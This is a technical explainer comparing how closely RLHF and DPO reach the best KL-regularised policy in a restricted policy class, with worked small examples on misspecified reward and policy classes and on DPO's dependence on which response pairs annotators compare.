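# How close RLHF and DPO come to the best policy in a restricted policy class

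## The best value a policy class allows, and how preference learning aims at it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to train a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict the judgments, then trains the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. DPO trains the language model on the judgments directly. The two methods provably have the same optimum when the language model can represent any behaviour. Real models have a fixed architecture and a finite number of parameters, so there are some behaviours they can't represent. The quality of the trained model then depends on how good the best behaviour it can represent is, and on how close training gets to that behaviour.

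### Policies, comparisons and rewards

For each prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, π(y|x). The policy class Π is the set of policies that the chosen architecture and trainable parameters can represent. A class that contains every possible policy is called "tabular", because its policies could be stored as a table with a free entry for each pair of prompt and response. No language model's class is close to tabular, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that make up its text) allows about 10^47 different ten-token responses, and no network has a parameter for each of them. Developers narrow the class further when they train only some of a model's layers.

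Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model of these choices, which supposes that every response has a hidden score, its true reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a response winning depends on its lead:

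P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two units higher about 88%. The model is an idealisation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but acknowledge that it is not a reasonable assumption when the data combine many raters' preferences.

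The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the odds. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that it does not change the best policy either. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward, but choosing a policy does not require knowing it.

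### The regularised value and the two stages of RLHF

RLHF and DPO both aim at a policy that earns high reward without straying far from the reference. The regularised value expresses this aim:

V(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x comes from the distribution of prompts and y from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL(p‖q) is the sum over responses of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), and the divergence between two policies is this sum averaged over prompts. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes it. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a learned reward is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

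Nobody can maximise V directly, since r is hidden. RLHF deals with this in two stages. The reward-modelling stage chooses, from a reward class F (the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent), the function r̂ under which the observed choices are most likely. If y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser, r̂ minimises

−E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))]

which is ordinary logistic regression on differences of reward. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, but F and Π need not match in size. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, cite a well-known system that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

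The policy-optimisation stage then replaces r with r̂ and maximises the regularised value over Π. It usually does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them with r̂ and shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones in small steps.

### The DPO loss, and where it needs every policy

DPO skips the separate reward model by means of a formula. If the maximisation of V runs over all policies whatever, the solution is

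π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. No other policy does as well: V is strictly concave over the set of all policies, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so it has a single maximiser.

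Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible response, which is out of the question. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round instead and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices that contains nothing unknown except π*. DPO puts a trainable policy π from Π in the place of π* and fits it by maximum likelihood, minimising

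−E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

This is the reward-modelling loss with r̂ replaced by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is called the implicit reward. Each policy defines its own implicit reward, so fitting that reward to the comparisons also fits the policy.

The formula for π* depends on the assumption that every policy is available. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in an appendix for "a general non-parametric policy class". Their theorem that implicit rewards can express any reward function, up to a shift for each prompt, relies on the same assumption. For each reward, some policy has the matching implicit reward, but that policy may not be in Π. As Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) emphasise in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, a network with a limited number of parameters can express only a small subset of all reward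 functions as implicit rewards, and the true reward will typically lie outside it. One can still compute and minimise the DPO loss in that case, but the argument that the policy with the lowest loss also has the highest value in Π no longer holds. The policy-optimisation stage of RLHF doesn't depend on the assumption, because it searches Π itself and never uses the formula.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation also assumes, without stating it, that π* ranks responses as people do. This assumption can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. For example, if the reference policy makes the worse of two responses ten times as likely as the better one, and the better one's reward is higher by β, then π* still makes the worse response about 3.7 times as likely (10/e). This is a fair reason to doubt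 that π* is what a developer wants at that β. It seems a weaker objection to the derivation, because the equation for r holds whichever response π* makes more likely. With unlimited comparisons that cover all responses, and with every policy available, DPO still reaches π*.

### How far any policy is from the optimum

Write V* for the unrestricted optimum, the value of π*. The loss from using some other policy has a simple form, which one gets by putting the equation for the reward back into V. For a single prompt,

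V(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Replacing r(y) by β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z makes π_ref drop out:

V(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero exactly when π = π*. So V* equals β log Z, averaged over prompts where there are several, and

V* − V(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

These steps follow the appendix by Rafailov and colleagues, with the constant kept explicit, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of the same proof. The divergence in the identity measures the distance from the optimum, while the penalty inside V measures the distance from the reference policy.

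Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the identity as a statement about belief. The reference policy is a prior, the reward is evidence, π* is the posterior, and training looks for the closest approximation to the posterior that the network can represent. They add that the posterior may well lie outside the set of distributions available to the network. The best the network can then do is the oracle value,

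V_Π = the maximum of V(π) over all π in Π

a term from Shi and colleagues. "Oracle" signals that finding it would take knowledge of the true reward. By the identity, the oracle policy is the member of Π with the smallest KL(π‖π*), and Swamy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies that generate text token by token.

If training returns a policy π̂, its total loss against the unrestricted optimum splits into two parts:

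V* − V(π̂) = (V* − V_Π) + (V_Π − V(π̂))

The approximation gap is V* − V_Π, and no training method can reduce it without changing the policy class, the reference policy or β. The shortfall is V_Π − V(π̂), the part of the total gap V* − V(π̂) that is attributable to RLHF or DPO.

### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues describe a small example with one prompt and three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. (They start from 2, 3 and 1, which give the same preferences.) The reference policy is uniform. The policy class has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. They study large β, but at β = 1 a short calculation gives all the values.

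The unrestricted optimum is V* = log((e + e² + 1)/3) ≈ 1.309. The optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e, e² and 1, which no value of θ produces. Within the policy class, raising the second response's probability relative to the third's lowers the first's relative to the third's by the same factor. The implicit rewards are (θ, −θ, 0) up to a constant, so the average of the first two always equals the third. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the first two average 1.5 rather than 0.

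The regularised value within the class peaks at θ ≈ −0.995, where V_Π ≈ 1.154.

| Policy | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | KL from reference | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (θ = 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Oracle policy (θ ≈ −0.995) | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.418 | 0.264 | 1.154 |
| Unrestricted optimum π* | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
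| Always response 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2.000 | 1.099 | 0.901 |

The approximation gap is about 0.155, which matches the divergence of the oracle policy from π*. The best policy in the class achieves half of the improvement over the reference that a tabular class would allow. It gives the best response almost exactly the right probability, but in doing so it nearly swaps the probabilities of the middling and worst responses. The gap shrinks towards zero when β is very large, because every good policy then stays close to the reference. It also shrinks towards zero when β is very small, because the class can come arbitrarily close to always giving the second response.

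The direction of the divergence affects which policy is selected. KL(π‖π*) averages over responses from the restricted policy, so it penalises putting probability on responses that are rare under π*. Minimising KL(π*‖π) would instead penalise putting low probability on responses that are common under π*. In the example, this reverse direction gives θ ≈ −0.68 and a value of about 1.142, which is 0.013 below the oracle value even with perfect knowledge of π* and no optimisation error. A policy that is close to π* by some other measure may therefore still miss the oracle value. The DPO loss is a different measure from either divergence. It measures fit to comparisons, and the policy that minimises it in this example depends on which pairs the annotators see.

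### Where a shortfall comes from

Misspecification is one source of the shortfall. A reward class is realisable if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is realisable if it contains π*; otherwise the class is misspecified. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives the typical example of a linear reward model used when the true reward depends on interactions between features. RLHF with such a model optimises the policy for the wrong reward. A misspecified policy class creates the approximation gap, and it can also cause a shortfall if the method selects a policy in Π other than the best one. To isolate these effects, theorists assume exact optimisation, meaning unlimited comparisons and perfect minimisation or maximisation at each stage.

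A second source of error is that real datasets are finite. With few comparisons, the fitted reward, whether explicit or implicit, reflects random variation in the sample. The data also need good coverage, meaning that their responses represent those a good policy would give. Where coverage is poor, the data contain little information about the rewards for those responses. One remedy is online DPO, which samples responses for comparison from the policy as it trains, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed dataset.

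Imperfect optimisation is the remaining source of shortfall. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and related algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate the regularised value. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues isolates the effect fairly well. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted each method's reward against its divergence from the reference policy. One version of PPO had access to the classifier itself, so a poor reward model or too few comparisons could not have limited it. DPO still earned more reward at the same divergence. Since both methods trained the same network, PPO must have fallen short of the best policy in the class.

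Yang and colleagues use nearly the same division in their analysis of preference training. They use separate error terms for the limited expressiveness of the policy class, the finite sample (an error that falls as 1/√N with N comparisons) and incomplete optimisation. These sources of error can interact, so a measured shortfall does not always divide cleanly among them. For instance, a larger reward class can remove misspecification but need more data to fit.

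### Regularised and unregularised reward

Some studies judge the final policy by its expected reward alone, without the penalty. They reason that developers want the penalty during training because the learned reward is unreliable far from the data, but the true reward doesn't have this flaw, so a score based on it doesn't need the penalty. Korbak and colleagues disagree, arguing that even with a perfect reward function, nobody would want a model that gives only the single highest-scoring text, and that the penalty preserves variety. They do allow that in tasks such as translation, one may care only about the best output.

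Including the penalty changes which policy is best. With the penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, and its ratio to the reference stays within fixed bounds, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows. Without it, the best policy is typically deterministic and the ratio can be infinite. In the three-response example, this best policy always gives the second response and gets a reward of 2, though its regularised value is lower than that of the untrained reference. The approximation gap is also zero, because the class contains policies arbitrarily close to this one. The policy that RLHF and DPO aim for, π*, has an expected reward of 1.575 and so appears to fall 0.425 short.

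Shi and colleagues call this last effect a policy bias and give it as a reason for using the regularised value, the objective both methods share. They contrast their choice with a 2024 analysis by Nika and colleagues, who measured unregularised reward and found the bias in both methods even with a realisable reward and exact optimisation. A bound on unregularised reward combines the reward lost to the penalty with the method's errors, so one must remove the bias before comparing it with a bound on V.

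Tests on larger models also use a different measure, because the true reward is unknown. For summarisation and dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues report how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, prefers a model's response to a baseline response. This win rate includes no penalty for distance from the reference policy, so a policy can raise its win rate by moving further from the reference while its regularised value falls.

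## What RLHF and DPO reach with unlimited data

With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, only the limits of the two classes can cause a shortfall. Shi and colleagues work out what each method then reaches, for every combination of a realisable or misspecified reward class with a realisable or misspecified policy class. The results rest on a property of the logistic loss that both methods minimise. If the true rewards of two responses differ by Δ, annotators prefer the first with probability σ(Δ). A fitted reward that puts the difference at d has an average loss on that pair of

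−σ(Δ) log σ(d) − (1 − σ(Δ)) log(1 − σ(d))

which is smallest at d = Δ. No function can therefore fit the comparisons better than the true reward r. If the compared pairs link all the responses to a prompt, the only functions that fit equally well are r plus a constant for each prompt. A class without r has to compromise, fitting some pairs worse in order to fit others better. In RLHF the reward class F does this fitting. In DPO the policy class Π does it, through the implicit rewards of its policies.

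| Reward class F | Policy class Π | RLHF reaches | DPO reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains r | Contains π* | V_Π, which equals V* | V_Π, which equals V* |
| Contains r | Lacks π* | V_Π | V_Π or less |
| Lacks r | Contains π* | V_Π or less | V_Π, which equals V* |
| Lacks r, equals the implicit rewards of Π | Lacks π* | V_Π or less, same as DPO | V_Π or less, same as RLHF |
| Lacks r, differs from the implicit rewards of Π | Lacks π* | V_Π or less, above or below DPO | V_Π or less, above or below RLHF |

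### Both classes realisable

When F contains r, RLHF's reward-modelling stage recovers r up to a constant for each prompt. The policy-optimisation stage then maximises the true regularised value and finds π*. DPO finds π* in one step. The implicit reward of π* is r minus a constant for each prompt, so π* attains the lowest possible loss. Any policy that attains this loss must have the same implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, and must therefore equal π* because probabilities add up to one.

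Yang and colleagues turn their objection about how π* ranks responses into a theorem that appears to contradict this. When π* favours the worse response of some pair, they argue, the two methods have different objectives, and RLHF settles where

log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + Δ/β

while DPO just keeps pushing the left-hand side further above the reference policy's log-ratio. That description suits a dataset in which each pair has one fixed winner, because the DPO loss then falls without limit as the log-ratio grows. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, the worse response wins a share 1 − σ(Δ) of the comparisons, and these push the log-ratio back down. The two forces balance exactly where RLHF settles, whichever response π* favours. Yang and colleagues also worry that DPO's gradient weakens before the policy comes to favour the better response. This is a concern about incomplete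 optimisation, which the theorem by Shi and colleagues assumes away.

### A restricted policy class

If F contains r but Π lacks π*, RLHF reaches the oracle value almost by definition. Its first stage recovers the true reward, and its second stage searches Π for the policy with the highest regularised value under that reward. If Π also contains the reference policy, RLHF is guaranteed not to lower the expected reward below that policy's. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its regularised value equals its expected reward. The policy that RLHF returns has at least this regularised value, and so at least this expected reward. DPO lacks this guarantee, and Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with unlimited data in which it lowers the expected reward.

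To prove that DPO can miss the oracle value, Shi and colleagues use one prompt with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.1. The policy scores each response by a weighted sum of its features and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The third response's features lie midway between those of the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs. The probabilities are therefore proportional to e^u, e^−u and 1 for some number u. The three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues has the same form but different rewards.

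The unrestricted optimum π* splits almost all its probability evenly between the two good responses, and its value is 0.1 × log((2e^10 + 1)/3) ≈ 0.959. No policy in the class can do this, because none can favour both good responses over the bad one. The best policies in the class put almost all their probability on one good response, with u ≈ 10 or u ≈ −10, and leave the bad response a probability of about 0.00005. Their value is V_Π ≈ 0.890. The approximation gap of 0.069 is almost exactly β log 2, which is the value lost by using one good response where π* uses two.

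DPO's implicit rewards for the three responses are βu, −βu and 0, up to a constant. The first response beats the third 73% of the time, which favors a positive u. The second beats the third equally often, which favors a negative u. The first two tie, which favors u = 0. If annotators see the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) equally often, the loss is symmetric about u = 0, and because it is also convex in u, its minimum is there. DPO therefore returns the uniform reference policy, whose value is 0.667, and the shortfall is 0.223.

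The uniform policy implies no preference between the good responses and the bad one, although the data show a clear preference. A policy with u = 10 has a much higher value but fits the comparisons worse, since it implies that the second response is worse than the third. This wrong ranking barely affects the policy's value, because the policy hardly ever produces the second response, but the DPO loss still penalises the ranking error.

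RLHF with a realisable reward class learns the rewards 1, 1 and 0 and finds one of the two oracle policies. (Exact optimisation matters here, because the gradient of the value is zero at the uniform policy, where training would start.)

How large DPO's shortfall is depends on β. Setting the derivative of V with respect to u to zero gives

sinh u = βu(cosh u + 2)

One solution is always u = 0. Other solutions exist only if β is below 1/3, because (sinh u)/u is less than (cosh u + 2)/3 for every nonzero u. When β is above 1/3, the reference policy is the best policy in the class, and DPO returns it and so reaches the oracle value.

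| β | V* | V_Π | Value of DPO's policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.667 | 0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.920 | 0.782 | 0.667 | 0.115 |
| 0.3 | 0.884 | 0.686 | 0.667 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.854 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

At β = 0.4 the policy is 0.187 below the unrestricted optimum, entirely because of the approximation gap. As β falls towards zero, the approximation gap vanishes and DPO's shortfall is at its largest, approaching 1/3. Which policy is best depends only on the ratio of the rewards to β, so widening the spread of rewards has the same effect as lowering β.

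The shortfall does not require an exact tie. Suppose the rewards are 1.1, 0.9 and 0, β is 0.1 and annotators see all three pairs equally often. DPO now favours the first response, with u ≈ 0.93, and its policy has a value of about 0.776. The oracle policy almost always gives the first response and has a value of about 0.990. The shortfall is 0.214, barely smaller than with the tie.

### A restricted reward class

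If Π contains π* but F does not contain r, DPO has the advantage. DPO never uses F, so it recovers π* as before. RLHF fits the wrong reward and then finds the best policy for that reward.

The same three responses show this when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Let Π contain every policy, and let F contain only the functions that give the third response the average of the other two rewards. Fitting the reward model now involves the same conflict as fitting the restricted policy did, and the fitted model gives all three responses equal rewards. With a constant reward, the best policy depends only on the penalty, so RLHF returns the reference policy. At β = 0.1, RLHF's policy is worth 0.667 and DPO's is worth 0.959.

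Here the oracle value equals V*, so RLHF's shortfall is 0.293. Unlike DPO's shortfall in the previous case, it doesn't disappear once β is large enough, because an unrestricted policy class always contains a policy better than the reference as long as the rewards differ. The shortfall is still 0.097 at β = 1, and it is close to 1/(9β) for large β.

This case arises only if F lacks some function that Π can express as an implicit reward. If F contained all the implicit rewards of Π, it would contain that of π*, and so would be realisable too. A reward model much smaller than the policy could well lack some of these functions, although a smaller class can still contain the true reward if that reward is simple.

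### Both classes restricted

When neither class is realisable, the outcome depends on how F relates to the implicit rewards of Π. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO tie if F is the same set as those implicit rewards. Both methods then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the fitted reward r̂ is the implicit reward of DPO's policy. That policy is therefore the best of all policies for r̂, and since it belongs to Π, the second stage of RLHF returns it. This holds even if r̂ is far from the true reward. If the restriction from the example applies to both classes, RLHF and DPO both return the uniform policy, worth 0.667, while the oracle policy is worth 0.890. Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO can do better than both in this situation.

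Under exact optimisation, a separate reward model therefore helps only if it can express something that the policy's implicit rewards can't. Even a larger reward class doesn't guarantee an advantage. Shi and colleagues prove that when the two sets of rewards differ and neither the reward class nor the policy class is realisable, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy.

One of their constructions keeps the restricted policy class and β = 0.1 from the symmetric example, and gives RLHF a reward class with a single function, such as one that assigns the three responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The best policy for this reward has u = 1 and gives the responses probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Its true value is 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO. RLHF does better even though its reward model has learned nothing from the data and ranks one of the two best responses last. The arbitrary reward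 happens to break the tie that keeps DPO at the uniform policy, but RLHF is still 0.161 below the oracle value.

The other constructions for this case are no more realistic. In one, Π contains every policy except π*. Policies in the class have values arbitrarily close to V*, but the class has no best policy, so the maximum that defines the oracle value does not exist. In another, Π leaves out the reference policy, which is where training normally starts, and the two methods differ by only about 0.0000045. These constructions rule out a general theorem in favour of either method, but they do not show how often each method would win with realistic classes, or by how much.

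Simpler classes can produce the same reversal. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, β is 1 and the oracle value is 1.154. Suppose annotators see all pairs equally often. DPO then arrives at a policy worth 1.109. If the reward model can only distinguish the best response from the other two, its rewards have the form (0, c, 0). The best fit is c ≈ 1.42, and RLHF comes within 0.001 of the oracle value. If the reward model can only distinguish the worst response from the other two, its rewards have the form (c, c, 0). The best fit is again c ≈ 1.42, but no policy in the class gains enough of this reward to outweigh the penalty for leaving the reference. RLHF therefore returns the reference policy, worth 1.000, and does worse than DPO.

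Each reward model has one parameter and is wrong about one pair of responses. The first fails to distinguish the two responses that a good policy seldom gives or has little power to separate. The second cannot identify the response that a good policy should give most often. When the reward class is misspecified, the outcome of RLHF therefore depends less on how many errors the reward model makes than on whether they affect the choice among the policies in Π.

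### Equivalence for any dataset

Swamy and colleagues prove two versions of the result that RLHF and DPO tie when the reward and policy classes match, and both hold for any dataset, whatever its size or coverage. They start by observing that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training comparisons, and that sampling from the policy adds none. This makes it puzzling that two-stage methods such as RLHF so often do better in practice.

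Their first theorem omits the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability). It assumes exact optimisation and a reward class that consists of exactly the functions log π(y|x) for π in Π. Then fitting a policy directly to the comparisons gives the same result as fitting a reward and optimising a policy for it. As in the proof of the tie above, both fits select the same function, and policy optimisation then returns the member of Π closest to a distribution already in Π, which is that distribution itself.

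The second theorem brings back the reference policy and compares RLHF with DPO itself. Swamy and colleagues must also assume that Π contains the policies that fit the comparisons best among all policies, both with and without the reference in the formula. They need this assumption because DPO fits log(π/π_ref), but the theorem still defines the reward class by log π, and dividing by π_ref can take a function out of that class. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by matching F to the implicit rewards with the reference included, so they don't need to assume that Π contains any particular policy.

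The further assumption is also a strong one for finite data. If no response appears in more than one comparison, an unrestricted policy can keep improving its fit by sending each loser's probability towards zero, so no best fit exists. The comparisons also do not determine the relative probabilities of responses outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues assume unique optima for simplicity and note that the argument otherwise applies to sets of optima. The two methods then share the same set of optima, but two training runs may end at different ones.

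In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues start the reward model and the policy from the same network, which they treat as a fairly faithful version of matching classes. Sharing a network makes the classes similar in size but not equal. The reward model processes the whole response before it outputs a single number, whereas an implicit reward is a sum of terms, one for each token, and the network computes each term without access to later tokens.

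A third theorem covers RLHF restricted to a subset of simple reward functions. RLHF then gives the same result as fitting a policy directly among only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, provided that Π contains the best policy for the fitted simple reward and the subset contains the reward implied by the best-fitting policy. Swamy and colleagues use this to argue that RLHF benefits from a smaller search, and that the benefit should vanish with unlimited data. This prediction holds if Π is realisable. If Π isn't realisable and F contains r, RLHF can keep its advantage however many comparisons there are, according to the results of Shi and colleagues.

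### Why a policy can be harder to represent than a reward

How likely is it that a reward class contains the truth when the policy class doesn't? Part of the answer lies in the way a language model produces text. It chooses one token at a time, so to represent π* it must give the right probabilities for the next token after every possible beginning of a response. Let s be the prompt together with the tokens so far, and define the soft value of s as

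U(s) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where the expectation is over the ways in which the reference policy would complete the response. The soft value is a kind of average of the rewards that can still follow, with extra weight on the high ones. For a complete response, it is just the reward. The optimal policy chooses the next token a with probability

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((U(s, a) − U(s))/β)

where U(s, a) is the soft value after adding a. The optimal policy therefore favours tokens that raise the soft value. Taking logarithms and adding up over a whole response makes the intermediate values cancel, leaving r(x, y) − U(x). At the prompt, U(x) equals β log Z(x), so the sum is the implicit reward of π* from the original derivation of DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this token-level form and show that DPO can be understood as fitting it.

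An example with two-token responses shows the difference between scoring a response and generating one. Suppose that each token is A or B, the reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the rewards of AA, AB, BA and BB are 2, 0, 1 and 1. A reward model only has to score the four complete responses, while the policy has to choose the first token before the second exists. The average reward is 1 whether the first token is A or B, but the soft value is 1.434 after A and 1 after B, so the optimal policy starts with A about 61% of the time.

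The number of possible completions grows exponentially with response length, and the soft value can be far harder to compute than the reward. For example, a prompt might ask for the prime factors of a large number, with a reward for a correct answer. A reward model could check an answer by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime. But if β is small enough for π* to concentrate on correct answers, the policy must have effectively found a factor before it writes the first digit.

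Swamy and colleagues note that converting between a policy and soft values is simpler than deriving either from a reward. A policy's scores for the next token determine the soft values of the available tokens up to a shared constant, so a logarithm or an exponential converts one to the other. Deriving either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. DPO's implicit reward has the form of a reward, but the network that computes it must already contain the solution to that problem.

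Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also extend the theorem about implicit rewards to rewards for individual tokens. Implicit rewards can express any such reward function, up to changes that leave the optimal policy the same. Every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, although that reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Like the original theorem, these results concern the set of all policies, not what a network of a given size can compute.

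The two-token example also shows that DPO can fall short of the oracle policy when a network can't represent the soft value. Suppose the policy must start with A or B with equal probability but can choose the second token freely. The unrestricted optimum is worth 1.240 and the oracle policy 1.217, an approximation gap of 0.023. After A, the oracle policy continues with A 88% of the time, as π* does, and RLHF with the true reward finds this policy. If annotators see all pairs equally often, DPO continues with A only about 85% of the time. It can't adjust the first token's probabilities to fit comparisons between responses that start with A and those that start with B, so it distorts the second token's probabilities to fit them better. DPO's policy is worth only 0.002 less than the oracle policy.

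## How DPO's answer depends on which responses are compared

Several of the results above assume that annotators see all pairs of responses equally often. This assumption matters when the policy class is restricted, because the policy DPO returns then depends on how often each pair is compared. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not remove this dependence.

### DPO as a weighted projection

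Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO chooses the implicit reward in its class that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) KL(σ(Δ) ‖ σ(d))

The sum is over pairs of responses, and n is how often annotators compare each pair. Δ is the true difference in reward, d is the difference in implicit reward, and the divergence is between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities σ(Δ) and σ(d). The average logistic loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on Δ, so minimising one also minimises the other. Gopalan and colleagues describe the result as a projection of the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards.

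If the policy class can represent the true reward, the weights n, which count how often each pair of responses is compared, do not affect DPO's answer. Otherwise, they determine which pairs DPO fits well at the expense of others.

DPO's dependence on which responses are compared is an instance of a general fact about maximum likelihood, which the econometrician Halbert White set out in 1982. When a statistical model can't represent the process that generated the data, the estimate converges, as data accumulate, to the member of the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In a regression, that member depends on where the observations lie. A straight line fitted to a curve has one slope if most of the points are at the left end and another if most are at the right. In DPO, the pairs that annotators compare correspond to these points.

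The oracle policy is also a projection. It minimises KL(π‖π*), which weights errors by how often the policy gives each response, not by how often annotators compared each pair. An error on two responses that the policy hardly ever gives therefore lowers the value only slightly, but DPO's projection penalises it heavily if annotators often compared those two.

### The three-response example again

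In the earlier example with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant. Each pair on its own would pull θ to a different place. The first response's reward is 1 lower than the second's, which requires 2θ = −1 and so θ = −0.5. Comparisons of the first and third responses require θ = 1, and comparisons of the second and third require θ = −2. DPO's θ is a compromise, which solves

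2n₁₂[σ(−1) − σ(2θ)] + n₁₃[σ(1) − σ(θ)] − n₂₃[σ(2) − σ(−θ)] = 0

| Method and ratio of pairs (1,2) : (1,3) : (2,3) | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.426 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.109 |
| DPO, 1 : 8 : 1 | 0.314 | 0.442, 0.236, 0.323 | 0.881 |
| DPO, 1 : 0 : 2 | −1.000 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | 1.154 |
| RLHF with the true reward, any of these ratios | −0.995 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.154 |

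With equal numbers of comparisons, DPO achieves about 70% of the largest improvement over the reference possible in the policy class. With the ratio 1 : 8 : 1, the best response becomes less likely than it was before training, and the expected reward falls from the reference's 1.000 to 0.913. Gopalan and colleagues ran a similar case with 5, 50 and 5 comparisons and got θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895.

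The harmful ratio arises whenever the two responses in each pair come independently from a model that gives the first and third responses each eight times as often as the second. The second response, which is the best, then makes up about 6% of the data, which seems realistic for a hard prompt. If the pairs came from the reference policy, the three kinds of comparison would be equally common.

In the third row, annotators never compare the first and third responses, and they compare the second and third twice as often as the first and second. With this mix of pairs, DPO almost exactly matches the oracle policy. But finding this ratio requires knowing the true rewards, and different rewards would need a different ratio.

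RLHF recovers the true reward from any of these mixes when its reward class contains that reward, so it returns the same policy each time. If the class did not contain the true reward, the reward-modelling stage would be as sensitive to the mix as DPO is, since it minimises the same loss.

### Why full coverage is not enough

Theories of preference learning often assume coverage, for instance that no policy in the class makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, C is 3 because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs a condition of this kind to converge to the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the example satisfies this condition, yet DPO still fails. Annotators can compare every pair any number of times, so no information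 about the reward is missing. But the policy class can't express all of this information, and the proportions in which the pairs are compared determine which part the learned policy reflects.

A larger policy class removes this problem only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that when every policy is available, DPO's optimum is the same for all ways of sampling the responses if and only if the preferences are exactly Bradley-Terry. Under that model, the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂, that y₂ beats y₃ and that y₃ beats y₁ add up to zero, because each is the difference between two responses' scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from Bradley-Terry by averaging the square of this sum over random triples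 of responses, and show that the average is zero only for Bradley-Terry preferences.

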